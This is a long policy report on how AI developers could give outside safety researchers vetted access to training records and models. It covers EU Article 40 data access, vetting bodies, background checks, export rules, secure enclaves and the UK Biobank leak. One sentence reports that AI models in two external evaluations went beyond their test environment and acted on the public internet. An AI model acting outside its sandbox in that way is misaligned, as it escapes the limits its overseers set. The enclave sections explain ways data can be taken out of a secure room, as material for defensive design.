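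The regulator of the country where the platform is established makes the decision. This is usually Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, whose *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) states that it was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then covered. A researcher elsewhere in the EU can apply through her own country's regulator, but that regulator's opinion doesn't bind the one making the decision. Within 80 working days, the deciding regulator must either send the platform a formal request for the data or tell the researcher why it won't. It can take longer in justified cases, and it may consult experts who have no ties to either side.

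The platform can object on two grounds: that it doesn't have the data, or that giving access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. The regulator then examines whether the platform has backed up its claim, how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether the conditions of access already deal with it. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations don't automatically justify refusing access, but they can justify stricter conditions. A similar rule for AI would let a developer insist that the researcher read its training records in a secure enclave, but wouldn't let it turn her away just because the records were valuable.

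If the regulator rejects the objection, the platform has five working days to ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator may decline to take part, and the outcome doesn't bind it. The mediation can't last more than 40 working days. A researcher can't start this process, although the regulator may invite her to join. Her remedy depends on national law. In Ireland she has 14 days after receiving a refusal to ask in writing for a review, under the amended statute in the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009).

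The rules took effect in late October 2025. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe a request for TikTok data that their team filed on the first day. The team wanted to study how paid political content had affected Romania's 2024 presidential election, and two of its three members had taken part in a pilot project on this kind of access. The Irish regulator refused the request on 19 February 2026 because it failed on five of seven points. Although the members worked full-time at universities, they hadn't proved that they were researchers, because their documents weren't in one of the regulator's official languages. They had also said too little about their independence, their security measures, their need for the data and what they would publish.

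Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame, since they applied before the regulators had published most of their guidance. Their main lesson is that applying is a legal procedure, which a university should prepare for with its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff. That requirement favours large institutions and excludes journalists and independent researchers who belong to no research organisation.

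Later applicants had no more success. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports 49 applications by 19 May 2026. Regulators still hadn't approved any by mid-September, almost eleven months after the scheme started, according to a conference talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller that Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. It isn't clear whether the criteria are too strict, the applications too weak or the regulators too short of staff. Goanta and Iamnitchi describe considerable resource limits at the regulators, so understaffing is probably part of the reason.

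Under another part of Article 40, platforms do the vetting themselves, and researchers who want publicly accessible data apply directly to the company. Bruns reports that X rejected about three quarters of these requests, while TikTok approved about three quarters. The two companies may have received different kinds of request, but a gap that wide suggests that a researcher's chances depend heavily on who decides. X also turned down researchers from outside the EU. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, the Commission's decision against X made clear that the law doesn't restrict access to public data to EU researchers, and that platforms can't refuse people just because they lack an affiliation. The researchers had a remedy because the Commission could overrule the platform.

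According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, which brings its search function under the data-access duty. The delegated act's examples of data that researchers can request include tests of new features and records of content moderation, but not training methods. So a vetted researcher would be more likely to learn how ChatGPT's search handles election questions than how OpenAI trained the model.

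### An independent intermediary

Harrington and Vermeulen propose something similar for AI models. An independent body would select and vet researchers before and after a model's release, so that developers don't have the final say over who gets privileged access. It would also hand out subsidised credits and authorise access to models, data and internal documents through a research API or another controlled environment.

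Harrington and Vermeulen suggest that an existing public body could take on the vetting voluntarily, or the industry could fund a new one. They also describe a review board, first proposed by Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford in 2022, with members from universities, industry, civil society and affected groups. The board would only make recommendations, which the developer could reject. They suspect that legislation may be necessary, because in 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute was struggling to get models before release even though companies had promised it access. Their model is Article 40, which leaves a company only narrow grounds to object.

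They wrote this in 2024, before the delegated act set out how applications under Article 40 would work. The results since then weaken the case for copying it as it stands. An independent body can stop a company from picking friendly researchers but still admit nobody if its staff can't process the applications or applicants can't tell what it requires. An AI version would need clear guidance for applicants and enough technical staff from the start.

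It would also need funding that doesn't make it dependent on the companies. Private auditors face the same problem, since they often work for the company they assess. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that standard terms prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between industry and auditing. A separate body would supervise the auditors under government-approved standards and could revoke their accreditation. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain from more auditing, but the safeguards would also bind those organisations. The rules on disclosure and waiting periods would work just as well for an intermediary that vets researchers.

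### Scientists choosing their peers

Scientists in a field usually know whose work is careful and can recognise a good research plan that looks odd to an official. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, chooses its own members. Goanta and Iamnitchi's case suggests that the result can depend heavily on who does the judging. Their plans for handling data followed standards that had won them research grants, which are mostly awarded on the judgement of other academics, yet the Irish regulator found the plans inadequate.

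This doesn't show that the academics were right, because the regulator was asking about confidentiality and legal liability, which grant reviewers may know little about. Peers also can't investigate whether a respected colleague has undisclosed ties to a foreign government. They tend to choose people they already know, which is hard on newcomers and researchers from other disciplines. Someone they pass over may never find out they considered her, so she has no decision to appeal. Peer selection is therefore better for judging competence than trustworthiness, and works best when someone else checks the latter.

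### When two bodies decide

A host can combine vetting bodies, and the effect depends on whether an applicant needs approval from both or from either one. Suppose that two bodies judge applicants independently. Each admits a qualified critic 70% of the time and a leaker 10% of the time. (These are invented numbers, since nobody has measured the real ones.)

If both vetters must approve an applicant, they admit 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of critics and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of leakers. If one approval is enough, an applicant stays out only when both refuse her, so they admit 1 − (0.3 × 0.3) = 91% of critics and 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19% of leakers.

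Suppose that 100 critics and 10 leakers apply. A single body admits 70 critics and one leaker on average. Requiring approval from both bodies shuts out another 21 critics and 0.9 of a leaker, or about 23 critics for each leaker stopped. Accepting either approval admits 21 more critics and 0.9 more of a leaker, so the ratio is the same. A host that would rather lose 23 good critics than admit one leaker should require both approvals. Otherwise, it should accept either. The choice depends on what the applicant wants to see. Someone who misuses credits for a public model can do little harm, so it makes sense to accept either approval by running two separate programmes with their own budgets. Someone who leaks a valuable training recipe could do great harm, which is a reason to require both.

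An appeal can recover some of the critics whom a strict rule shuts out. Suppose that a separate reviewer looks at the refusals, with new evidence from the applicants, and admits half of the critics but only 5% of the leakers. Under the rule that both bodies must agree, there are two ways to use this reviewer:

| Rule | Critics admitted | Leakers admitted |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 70% | 10% |
| Both must agree | 49% | 1% |
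| Either suffices | 91% | 19% |
| Both must agree; anyone refused can appeal | 74.5% | About 6% |
| Both must agree; appeal only if the two bodies disagreed | 70% | 1.9% |

Surprisingly, the last rule admits as many critics as a single body would, and about a fifth as many leakers. The two bodies disagree about 42% of critics but only 18% of leakers, so the applicants who reach the reviewer have a much higher ratio of critics to leakers than the full pool.

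This depends on the bodies making different mistakes. If both require a university post, they will refuse the same independent researcher. If they always agreed, every rule without an appeal would admit 70% of critics and 10% of leakers. Pairing a security agency with a panel of scientists would therefore be more useful than pairing it with another security agency. Appeals also help only those who use them, and a short deadline such as Ireland's 14 days may discourage an academic without a lawyer more than a leaker backed by a foreign state.

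The 70% is also an average, so the body could be admitting nearly all mild critics and hardly any harsh ones. Under Liang's review board, an applicant would need approval from both the board and the developer. If the developer refused applicants because they were harsh critics, the board couldn't overrule it, and an appeal to the developer wouldn't help either. The appeal has to go to someone who can overrule the body that refused.

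### Signs of capture

A vetting body is captured when it serves the people it should be checking, usually the host. The clearest sign is that it admits no critics. An outsider can check whether any admitted researcher has published something the host disliked, before or after getting access. If none has after several rounds, the selection is probably biased, or critics have stopped applying because they expect to be rejected.

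A low admission rate is weaker evidence of capture. Europe's regulators had approved nobody by September 2026, but nothing suggests that they were favouring applicants friendly to the platforms, since none of those had been approved either. A captured body admits friendly applicants and refuses critics with similar qualifications. Someone outside the body can check for this only by seeing the refused applications as well as the successful ones.

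Another sign is that the body publishes no criteria, which lets it invent a reason after seeing who has applied. A third is that it refuses people without explanation. An applicant who isn't given a reason can't tell whether the problem was her security plan or her last paper, and has nothing to argue against on appeal. Goanta and Iamnitchi, by contrast, could list the five points on which they had failed, so they and other applicants knew what to fix.

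## Checking the people who are admitted

A vetting body may like a researcher's proposal and still know little about her. Confirming where she works takes little effort, but a spy with a real university post would pass. A full government investigation goes much deeper but can take longer than the study. The check that the United States runs on people who handle dangerous pathogens falls between the two.

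| | Identity check | Pathogen check | US security clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Her university or employer | A registered laboratory | A government agency, or an employer with a classified contract |
| What the checkers examine | Identity documents, affiliation, sanctions lists | Criminal, immigration, security, military and mental health records | Also finances, foreign ties and, where needed, interviews |
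| Average time | Probably days | Not stated in the official guidance | 197 days for Secret, 243 for Top Secret |
| How long it lasts | Until her post or project ends | Up to three years | While she keeps the job and needs the access |
| Cost | Small | Not stated in the official guidance | From $455 for Secret and $5,890 for Top Secret |

### Identity and affiliation

The host checks the researcher's passport, asks her university to confirm her post, and searches for her name on sanctions and export-control lists. It should find the university's contact details itself, since a forged letter can include a false phone number. It refuses her if her documents are false, her affiliation has ended or her name is on a list. As a rough guide to cost, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most US background investigations, charges government customers $140 for a basic search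 of federal records (DCSA, 2025).

Even this check can turn away people who should be admitted, such as the full-time academics whom the Irish regulator refused. A host can make that less likely by saying in advance which documents and languages it accepts.

The check can't detect bad intentions in someone with a genuine passport and job. That may not matter much if that person will see only a model's outputs. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a 2026 Just Security essay, says this kind of screening is enough for most employees of American AI companies.

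### The pathogen check

American laboratories must register to hold "select agents and toxins", the pathogens and poisons that the government regulates most tightly. Anyone who could get hold of one must first have a security risk assessment. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* sets out the procedure. The laboratory's Responsible Official, who acts as the sponsor, adds the applicant to the laboratory's registration and obtains an identifying number for her. The applicant fills in a form, the official signs it, and the laboratory sends it to the FBI with her fingerprints. FBI analysts search databases and report to one of the two agencies that run the programme, and that agency grants or denies access.

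A statute lists the grounds for refusal. They include:

- an indictment or conviction for a crime that carries more than a year in prison
- unlawful drug use
- unlawful presence in the country
- commitment to a mental institution
- a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces
- membership of a terrorist organisation
- citizenship of a country that the United States designates as a sponsor of terrorism, unless she is a permanent US resident.

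The agencies can also refuse anyone federal investigators reasonably suspect of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. Marijuana use in the past year counts as unlawful drug use even in states that allow it.

According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, approval lasts up to three years, and a second laboratory can add an approved person without a new check. A laboratory can ask for faster processing for good cause, such as a short visit by a prominent researcher. Unapproved visitors can enter if an approved person escorts them and they have no access to the pathogens. Anyone refused has 180 days to appeal.

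The FBI continues to monitor people after approving them, including through automatic notices of arrests. By July 2024 it had completed 88,536 assessments and found 500 people restricted, according to the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024). That is about 0.6% of assessments, though some of these were probably renewals for the same people. The low rate doesn't show that the check works, because people with a disqualifying record may not apply and a dangerous person with a clean record would pass.

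The pathogen check is still the most promising of the three models for AI know-how. The grounds for refusal are public, a foreign scientist can pass, and approval can move with her from one host to another. An AI version would need its own statute, since a private company can't order an FBI database search. Lawmakers would also have to rethink the grounds for refusal. The list of state sponsors of terrorism has never included China, the country that American officials worry about most in AI, so a Chinese scientist could pass the pathogen check unless investigators had a specific reason to suspect her.

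### A full security clearance

A security clearance makes someone eligible to see classified information. The rules for contractors' staff are in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The contractor first decides that an employee needs classified information for a government contract. The employee then proves her citizenship, gives fingerprints and completes a long questionnaire called the SF 86. Investigators check her answers against records and, if necessary, interview people. An adjudicator decides whether her access is "clearly consistent" with national security, using guidelines that cover foreign influence, money troubles and drug use, among other things. She signs a non-disclosure agreement in front of a witness. Even then, she may see only what she needs to know for her task.

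The recruitment site ClearanceJobs reports the latest averages for contractors' staff:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

These figures cover all cases, while the lower totals in ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), 156 and 227 days, cover only the fastest 90%, so the difference doesn't show that the process slowed down. GAO, Congress's auditor, has also found official data on clearance times too unreliable for proper oversight.

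The agency hopes AI will speed up background checks. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quotes an official who describes using AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human. But most of the wait would remain even if record searches were faster, because the decision now takes longer than the investigation.

The government pays for the clearance. The prices in the first table cover only the investigation. For the investigation and the decision together, the Defense Department pays $735 for Secret and $6,240 for Top Secret. Continuous vetting, which means automated record checks for as long as someone holds a clearance, adds $83 to $95 a year. It has largely replaced reinvestigating people every few years, but somebody has to follow up the alerts it produces. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce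 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* shows the backlog of alerts that needed further investigation growing from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026.

### Why clearances suit AI research badly

A researcher can't apply for a security clearance herself. A contractor can request one only for its own employees and consultants, and only if they need classified information for a contract. It may not build up "a cache of cleared employees" in case they prove useful. So a developer can't get a researcher cleared to see a training recipe that is secret but not classified.

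She also has to be a US citizen. The government can give a Limited Access Authorization to a foreigner with rare skills that a contract urgently needs, if no suitable citizen is readily available. This authorization never covers Top Secret or intelligence information.

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), examined how quickly the US government could bring in outside AI experts during a crisis. Even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance usually takes several more months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence takes six months to over a year. Some of these steps can overlap, but LawAI thinks a crisis would require people within days or weeks. Interim clearances can save several months, though some agencies restrict them so heavily that they are of little use.

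A scientific study can wait longer than a crisis can, but the method a researcher applied to study may no longer be in use when she gets her clearance. An average Top Secret clearance takes 243 days. In that time, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by about half at the older estimate of algorithmic progress (threefold a year) and by about 70% at the newer one (sixfold a year).

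LawAI also found that agencies judge past drug use by different standards, and that these standards may disqualify or discourage people from places like Silicon Valley. An expert with shares in an AI company faces conflict-of-interest rules and may not want to sell the shares for a few weeks of government work.

Academics have a further reason to hesitate, because the standard non-disclosure agreement binds the signer for life unless the government releases her in writing. Someone who publishes for a living may not want to spend the rest of her career keeping track of which ideas she learned in a classified briefing.

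LawAI's main remedy is a reserve corps of experts who get their clearances in advance, keep their ordinary jobs and start work when the government calls them. This would remove most of the wait without weakening the check. The government would have to recruit the experts itself or change its rules, because a contractor that had people cleared just in case would come close to building the "cache" of cleared staff that the regulations forbid. The corps would still exclude most foreigners, who make up a large share of the field.

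### How export law reaches a foreign researcher

US law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the rule, calls this a "deemed export". BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* says that a company intending to transfer controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States needs a licence if sending the same technology to that person's home country would require one. Some technologies and countries have exceptions.

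Under BIS guidelines, her home country is the one where she most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. The rule doesn't cover U.S. permanent residents or, according to International Trade Compliance Update, "protected individuals" under immigration law.

Suppose a scoring rule used in training were controlled, and exporting it to China required a licence but exporting it to Canada didn't. A researcher born in China who later became a Canadian citizen could read it in California without a licence, and so could a Chinese citizen with a US green card. A Chinese citizen on a work visa would need a licence.

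It is often unclear whether AI know-how is controlled. An article in Just Security argues that a model's outputs can be controlled technology, depending on the exchange. Someone who tests whether a model helps with chemical weapons might therefore receive controlled information even if the model isn't controlled. For two weeks in June 2026, the Commerce Department went further and required a licence before any foreigner could use two Anthropic models.

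Each licence application covers one person. The company must send that person's passport, visa, work permit and résumé, along with a letter of explanation and a technology control plan, according to a law firm's summary of the guidelines (Troutman Pepper, 2024). Officials check for an unacceptable risk that the technology will reach unauthorised users, and they can attach conditions. The company must keep the person away from the controlled work until officials decide. Separate rules cover military technology, and the policy under those rules is to refuse applications for Chinese nationals.

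### Technology control plans

A technology control plan sets out in writing who may use controlled technology and under what conditions. Arms makers, chip makers and universities have used such plans for decades. BIS looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

A chip maker's plan might be to list the design files that require a licence, keep them in a restricted folder and log who opens them. Just Security points out that this isn't enough for an AI company, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in any file. The company should therefore log what people ask its internal models and what the models answer.

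The plan should also match the depth of the check to the harm that the person could do. Just Security proposes roughly three levels:

| What the person can do | Check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and sanctions lists |
| Query unreleased models, or run tests on weapons or hacking | A review of "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties or contact with their officials |
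| Move model weights or switch off safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, factors borrowed from clearance decisions, and continuous vetting |

The essay is about employees, but the same levels would work for visitors. It has no separate level for training methods, which probably belong in the third because a visitor can remember a method after she leaves.

California law makes the deeper checks harder, and most frontier developers have their headquarters there. If an employer pays an outside firm for an investigative report on someone, that person has a right to ask for a copy. A counterintelligence specialist told the Senate that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because they don't want to show a suspected spy the evidence. Just Security suggests that the government do the sensitive part of the check and give the company only a recommendation. This would keep the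 evidence secret, but an innocent researcher would have nothing specific to dispute on appeal.

### Vetting individuals or excluding nationalities

Just Security argues for judging foreign researchers by their own contacts and conduct. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, and 72% of AI researchers educated in China now work at American institutions. Keeping foreigners away from frontier models would drive many of them to competitors, and China is already recruiting. Its recruitment programmes have also targeted top researchers with no ties to China, so a ban based on nationality would miss some of the people who most need scrutiny.

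The case for exclusion is that individual checks are least reliable where the threat is greatest. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes how a hostile state's spies could recruit agents at every level of an AI project. By some measures nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China, and according to the article, it might be impossible to complete background checks on many of them. An American investigator can't easily interview a researcher's former neighbours in Shanghai or inspect her bank records there. A foreign government can also threaten relatives who still live under its control, so a researcher who was honest when she passed the check might later give in.

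These are good reasons for caution, but they apply to people whose history investigators can't verify and whose families a hostile state can reach. Many foreign researchers don't fit that description, and some citizens do. Neither Just Security nor AI Frontiers gives figures on how often foreign nationals leak compared with citizens, so their evidence doesn't show how much a ban would improve security.

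The best compromise is to exclude people from particular tasks. Just Security itself accepts that companies may have to keep Chinese nationals out of some tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, because they couldn't get a licence. When a host can't complete a proper check on a researcher, it could likewise withhold its few most valuable training methods and let her study everything else. It should tell her that the unfinished check is the reason, so that she can offer more evidence.

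### How many innocent people a screen refuses

Leakers are rare, so even an accurate screen refuses mostly innocent people. As an invented example, suppose 2,000 researchers apply and two of them would later leak something. Suppose also that the screen catches 80% of leakers and wrongly refuses 5% of everyone else. On average, it stops 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 leakers and turns away 1,998 × 0.05 ≈ 100 innocent people, or about 62 for each leaker stopped. The remaining 0.4 leakers get in.

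The host can't tell which of the refused applicants are leakers, so it shouldn't treat a refusal as proof of guilt or pass it on to other hosts as a warning. It could instead investigate the 102 or so refused applicants at $5,890 each, which would cost about $600,000, compared with $11.8 million to investigate all 2,000 applicants. If the investigation cleared 90% of the innocent and mistakenly cleared 10% of the leakers, about 10 innocent people would remain shut out and the host would still stop 1.4 leakers.

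Reviewing refusals does uncover mistakes. In the early years of the pathogen check, up to late 2008, officials overturned 21 of the 51 refusals that were appealed, according to the CDC, the US public health agency that helps run the programme. The people who appealed probably had stronger cases, so the error rate among all refusals may have been lower.

### Why the size of the group matters

Suppose each admitted person independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking in any year. The chance that nobody in a group of *n* people leaks in a year is 0.995 to the power *n*, and the chance of at least one leak is one minus that.

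| People admitted | At least one leak in a year | At least one leak in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 14% |
| 30 | 14% | 36% |
| 100 | 39% | 78% |

Even if better vetting halved each person's risk, a group of 100 would still have a 22% chance of a leak within a year. To make a group of 100 as safe as a group of 10, the host would have to cut each person's risk to a tenth, which no check has been shown to do. It is usually easier to give fewer people access to the most sensitive material.

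Compartments limit how much one person can leak. If the host divides a secret into ten parts and shows each part to ten different people, the chance of at least one leak is still 39%, but a single leaker gives away only a tenth of the secret. This works only if the parts are of little use alone, and a training trick that fits in one sentence can't be divided.

Researchers' risks of leaking aren't independent. One hacked computer system could expose everyone's notes, and a public quarrel with the host could anger many researchers at once. If each researcher's risk stays the same, this makes a leak-free year more likely but a bad year much worse.

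### After the check

A background check is better at finding a false identity, a criminal record or an undisclosed tie than at predicting what someone will do two years later. It also doesn't prevent accidental leaks, such as when a loyal and usually careful researcher leaves her notes on a train.

Edward Snowden, a cleared insider at the National Security Agency, leaked its secrets in 2013. Anne Neuberger, who became the agency's chief risk officer afterwards, told AI Frontiers that it had to recognise "trusted insiders could pose real threats." The agency began requiring two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks, and it monitored cleared staff for unusual behaviour.

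An AI host can do the same with visitors, and it can also control where they work. A researcher who reads training records on the host's own machines, with no way to copy them, can't take the files home if she later decides to leak them, though she can still remember the scoring rule.

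## Building a secure place to work, and the role of national research resources

To let visitors read training records without taking copies home, the host needs a secure enclave, meaning a controlled room or computing environment. Statistical agencies have run these for more than twenty years so economists can study individual firms' survey answers that the agencies can't publish.

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) opened a secure research facility in January 2004. South and Corti, of the ONS, describe its first version as a set of standalone computers, managed by a team of four, in a secure room that researchers had to book and travel to. The facility is now called the Secure Research Service, and approved researchers can reach it through an online portal. By July 2026 the ONS counted 868 active projects.

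### How an enclave works

A developer could build an enclave for the researcher who wants to know whether a training method makes models hide their reasoning. Her visit would go like this:

1. She applies with a research question, a list of the records she needs and a description of the results she hopes to take out. The vetting body approves the project as well as the person.
2. She takes a short training course and signs the rules. At the door or the login screen, staff or software confirm that she is the approved person. If the enclave is a room, she leaves her phone and bag outside.
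3. She works at a terminal that shows the records but doesn't store them. The files and calculations stay on the host's servers. The terminal has no internet connection, no printer and no socket for a memory stick.
4. The system logs every file she opens and every command she runs. Staff can lock her session if she does something odd, such as opening hundreds of files that have nothing to do with her question.
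5. When she has a result, she moves it to a holding area. A member of staff reads it, then releases it, sends it back for changes or refuses it.

As the last step, ONS officers check everything researchers want to remove, including tables, descriptive text and full papers, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance*. They assess whether the output fits the project's aims and protects the people and firms in the data.

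### The Five Safes

Statisticians group these controls under five headings. *Five Safes*, by Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, presents them as a tool for designing and judging access to sensitive data. The middle column below gives the ONS's definitions, and the right-hand column applies them to a developer's training records.

| | In a statistical enclave | In an enclave for training records |
|---|---|---|
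| Safe projects | Valuable, ethical research with clear public benefits | A safety question that needs these records |
| Safe people | Trained and accredited researchers | Researchers who have passed a check that fits the harm they could do |
| Safe settings | Access only through the agency's secure technology | A terminal or room that the host controls |
| Safe data | Records without names or other identifying details | Only the relevant records, with models labelled A and B where possible |
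| Safe outputs | Results that can't identify anyone | Results that contain neither weights nor the details of a secret method |

Desai and colleagues consider the likely users, their training, the environment and the anonymity of the data together, so a host can accept a weakness in one area if it is strong in the others. For example, an agency that has removed almost all personal detail from its data can be less strict about who sees it.

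The comparison with AI is weakest on safe data. Statisticians remove names so that a leaked file does less harm, but a training recipe has no names to remove. The host can hide the method for a while by having the researcher compare models labelled only A and B. Once she needs to read the scoring rule, the host can't remove the sensitive part without removing what she came to study, so all the protection has to come from controls under the other four headings.

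Checking AI outputs is harder too, because the checker has to know the secret method to notice that a chart reveals it, so one more person knows it. A statistician, by contrast, can often see that a table describes a single firm without knowing which firm.

Reviewers can't check some outputs by reading them. Suppose the researcher trains a small classifier to detect hints in a model's activations and asks to take it home. A simple classifier might have 10,000 numbers, or about 20 kilobytes. A 1,000-word recipe is about 5 kilobytes, so a dishonest researcher could hide the recipe among the numbers. The host should keep the classifier and release only its accuracy.

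### Delay

Welpton (2025), in *Trusted Research Environment Survey 2024*, reports that many researchers believe it takes more than twelve months to get access to data through statistical enclaves. They often didn't understand the whole process or know how long each part should take. These are impressions, and measured times might be shorter. Welpton wants data owners and enclaves to publish the times so that researchers know what to expect.

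Delays also arise when outputs are checked before release. *Processes*, by Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation, reports complaints that these checks take longer than they used to, and that some staff now want to see a full report when they once accepted just the relevant sections. Users of one enclave described much longer waits for both data and outputs, with no clear explanation. The ONS tried to speed up its own checks by moving to a single level of clearance for all outputs.

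A host needs enough output checkers for as long as its projects stay open, because researchers may ask for outputs throughout. The ONS started 254 projects in the year to July 2026 and had 868 open. If that pace is typical, a project stays open for about 3.4 years (868 ÷ 254).

A year's delay is a bigger problem in AI research than in economics, because the developer may have replaced the method by the time the researcher sees it. A host could open the records of retired methods first, with lighter checks, since a thief would gain less from them. Findings from those records would still help to show whether that kind of training hides reasoning, though they would be weaker evidence about current models.

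Part of the delay comes from approving projects one at a time. Researchers told the Office for Statistics Regulation that they struggle to describe their analysis in detail before they have explored the data. In February 2024 Ed Humpherson, who leads the office's regulatory work, argued for replacing "safe projects" with "safe programmes". An agency would approve a broad area of research, so researchers wouldn't have to reapply for every related question. Some people doubted that this was legal or that it fitted a framework built around security, and one objected on ethical grounds to sharing data for such broad reasons.

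For AI, how broad approval should be probably depends on the material. Broad approval makes sense for experiments on a model's behaviour or internals, where one result often suggests the next question. Narrow approval is better for scoring rules and other recipes, because the host can't take back anything the researcher has read.

### How data left UK Biobank's platform

UK Biobank is a British charity that holds genetic, medical and lifestyle data on 500,000 volunteers. In April 2026 a researcher told the charity that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace. Staff then found two more listings. UK Biobank (2026) published its oversight committee's investigation in June. The files contained no names or addresses, and the charity believes nobody bought them.

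All three datasets had come from the charity's cloud platform. Its rules and technical controls restricted downloads of individual volunteers' records, but researchers could still export their results, and nobody checked the exports. The charity knew about this gap, and in 2025 it had agreed with the government and NHS England to keep family doctors' records off the platform until it had checks on exports.

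According to the investigation, the people who took the data in two of the three cases had used someone else's account. At one hospital, a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project used a colleague's login. At another, a temporary employee used a registered researcher's account. These explanations come from the researchers in charge of the projects, and the committee had little opportunity to verify them independently. If they are right, the people who took the data had never been through the charity's approval process, which differs from The Next Web's description of the breach as a contract violation by trusted researchers.

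A background check on an account holder is therefore worth little if anyone with her password can log in. Staff at the door of a physical room would probably have turned both people away. An output check would probably also have caught the files, because a table of individual records looks different from a table of results.

UK Biobank closed the platform and said it wouldn't reopen until it had such a check, done by hand at first and later by software due in early 2027. It expects this to make a repeat impossible. That may be nearly true for large tables of records, but no check on files can stop someone from leaving with a short method they have memorized.

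The charity let most researchers download data to their own computers from 2012 until mid-2024, and it now has to make sure they delete the copies when their projects end. The Next Web mentions an earlier finding that UK Biobank data had leaked dozens of times through GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A developer that has already emailed training documents to outsiders would have the same problem, because an enclave can't protect copies made before it opened.

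A workplace can be insecure even when everyone in it is honest. OpenAI (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI models in two external evaluations went beyond the intended test environment and acted on the public internet. Testers had deliberately given the models internet access in one evaluation and had left it open by mistake in the other.

### Reading rooms for frontier models

Governments keep their most sensitive documents in a stricter kind of enclave called a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose that outsiders audit frontier models in SCIFs.

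Volkov and colleagues begin with two leaked models, Meta's LLaMA and one from the French company Mistral. Mistral had shared its model with a few other companies, and an employee of one of them leaked it in January 2024. Volkov and colleagues expected developers to react to such leaks by offering outsiders only an API, which would protect the weights but rule out most work on a model's internals.

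An auditor could have full access to the model in a SCIF. She would hand over her phone and belongings at the entrance. The room would block sound and electromagnetic signals, staff would search it regularly for hidden devices, and armed guards would protect it. Volkov and colleagues also suggest a less strict version, a laptop that can only connect to the developer's research system. It would have no USB or video ports, and the developer could lock it remotely if its user behaved strangely. Both versions limit the auditor to what Volkov and colleagues call "human-bandwidth" access, meaning what she can read on a screen and type on a keyboard.

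The proposal is an opinion piece, and its authors acknowledge that the leaks didn't come specifically from audits. They believe SCIFs could be cost-effective in universities and cities with many AI companies, perhaps by using rooms that universities already have. But they leave for later work how much a SCIF would cost and whether it would cut an auditor's productivity by 20% or by a factor of ten. That difference could decide whether the idea is practical, because a study that takes 20 working days in an ordinary office would take 25 days in the first case and 200 in the second.

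The proposal also doesn't settle the cost of computing. Running a frontier model takes many expensive chips, so the room would have to contain them or have a secure link to the developer's servers. Volkov and colleagues think this would benefit academics by letting them use hardware they couldn't otherwise afford.

### Why an enclave guards weights better than ideas

Suppose a visitor smuggles in a small device and types what she sees on the screen into it. At 60 words a minute and about five characters a word, she copies 300 characters a minute, or 5 bytes a second. Copying a 500-gigabyte weight file would take her over 3,000 years. Copying a 1,000-word training recipe would take her 17 minutes, and she could also memorise it without using a device.

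The same arithmetic applies to other ways of taking data out of the enclave. The table assumes that a photo of the screen captures 3,000 bytes, that a memory stick copies 100 megabytes a second, and that the training code has 50,000 lines of 40 characters each.

| Way out | 500 GB of weights | 2 MB of training code | 1,000-word recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory stick | 83 minutes | Under a second | Under a second |
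| One photo of the screen each second | Over 5 years | 11 minutes | 2 seconds |
| Results that nobody reads, up to 10 MB a day | 137 years | The same day | The same day |
| Typing | Over 3,000 years | 111 hours | 17 minutes |
| Memory | Impossible | The main ideas at most | Feasible |

Removing the USB socket protects the weights almost completely, because a thief would then have to type them out. If she compressed the file to a fifth of its size, the typing would still take more than 600 years. A daily limit on the size of outputs would also protect the weights for a century, even if the person checking outputs is careless.

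The host can protect most of a long body of training code by banning phones and reading every output, because nobody can memorise 50,000 lines. These measures do very little to stop someone from stealing a short recipe, because a person can memorise it.

An enclave still gives ideas some protection. A visitor who has to leave her notes inside may forget the exact settings that make a method work well. The logs also record who opened the recipe, which narrows the list of suspects after a leak and may deter some people. But they can't show whether a visitor later described it to a competitor. For a short recipe, the host has to rely mainly on background checks, a small number of readers and an agreement about what they may say afterwards.

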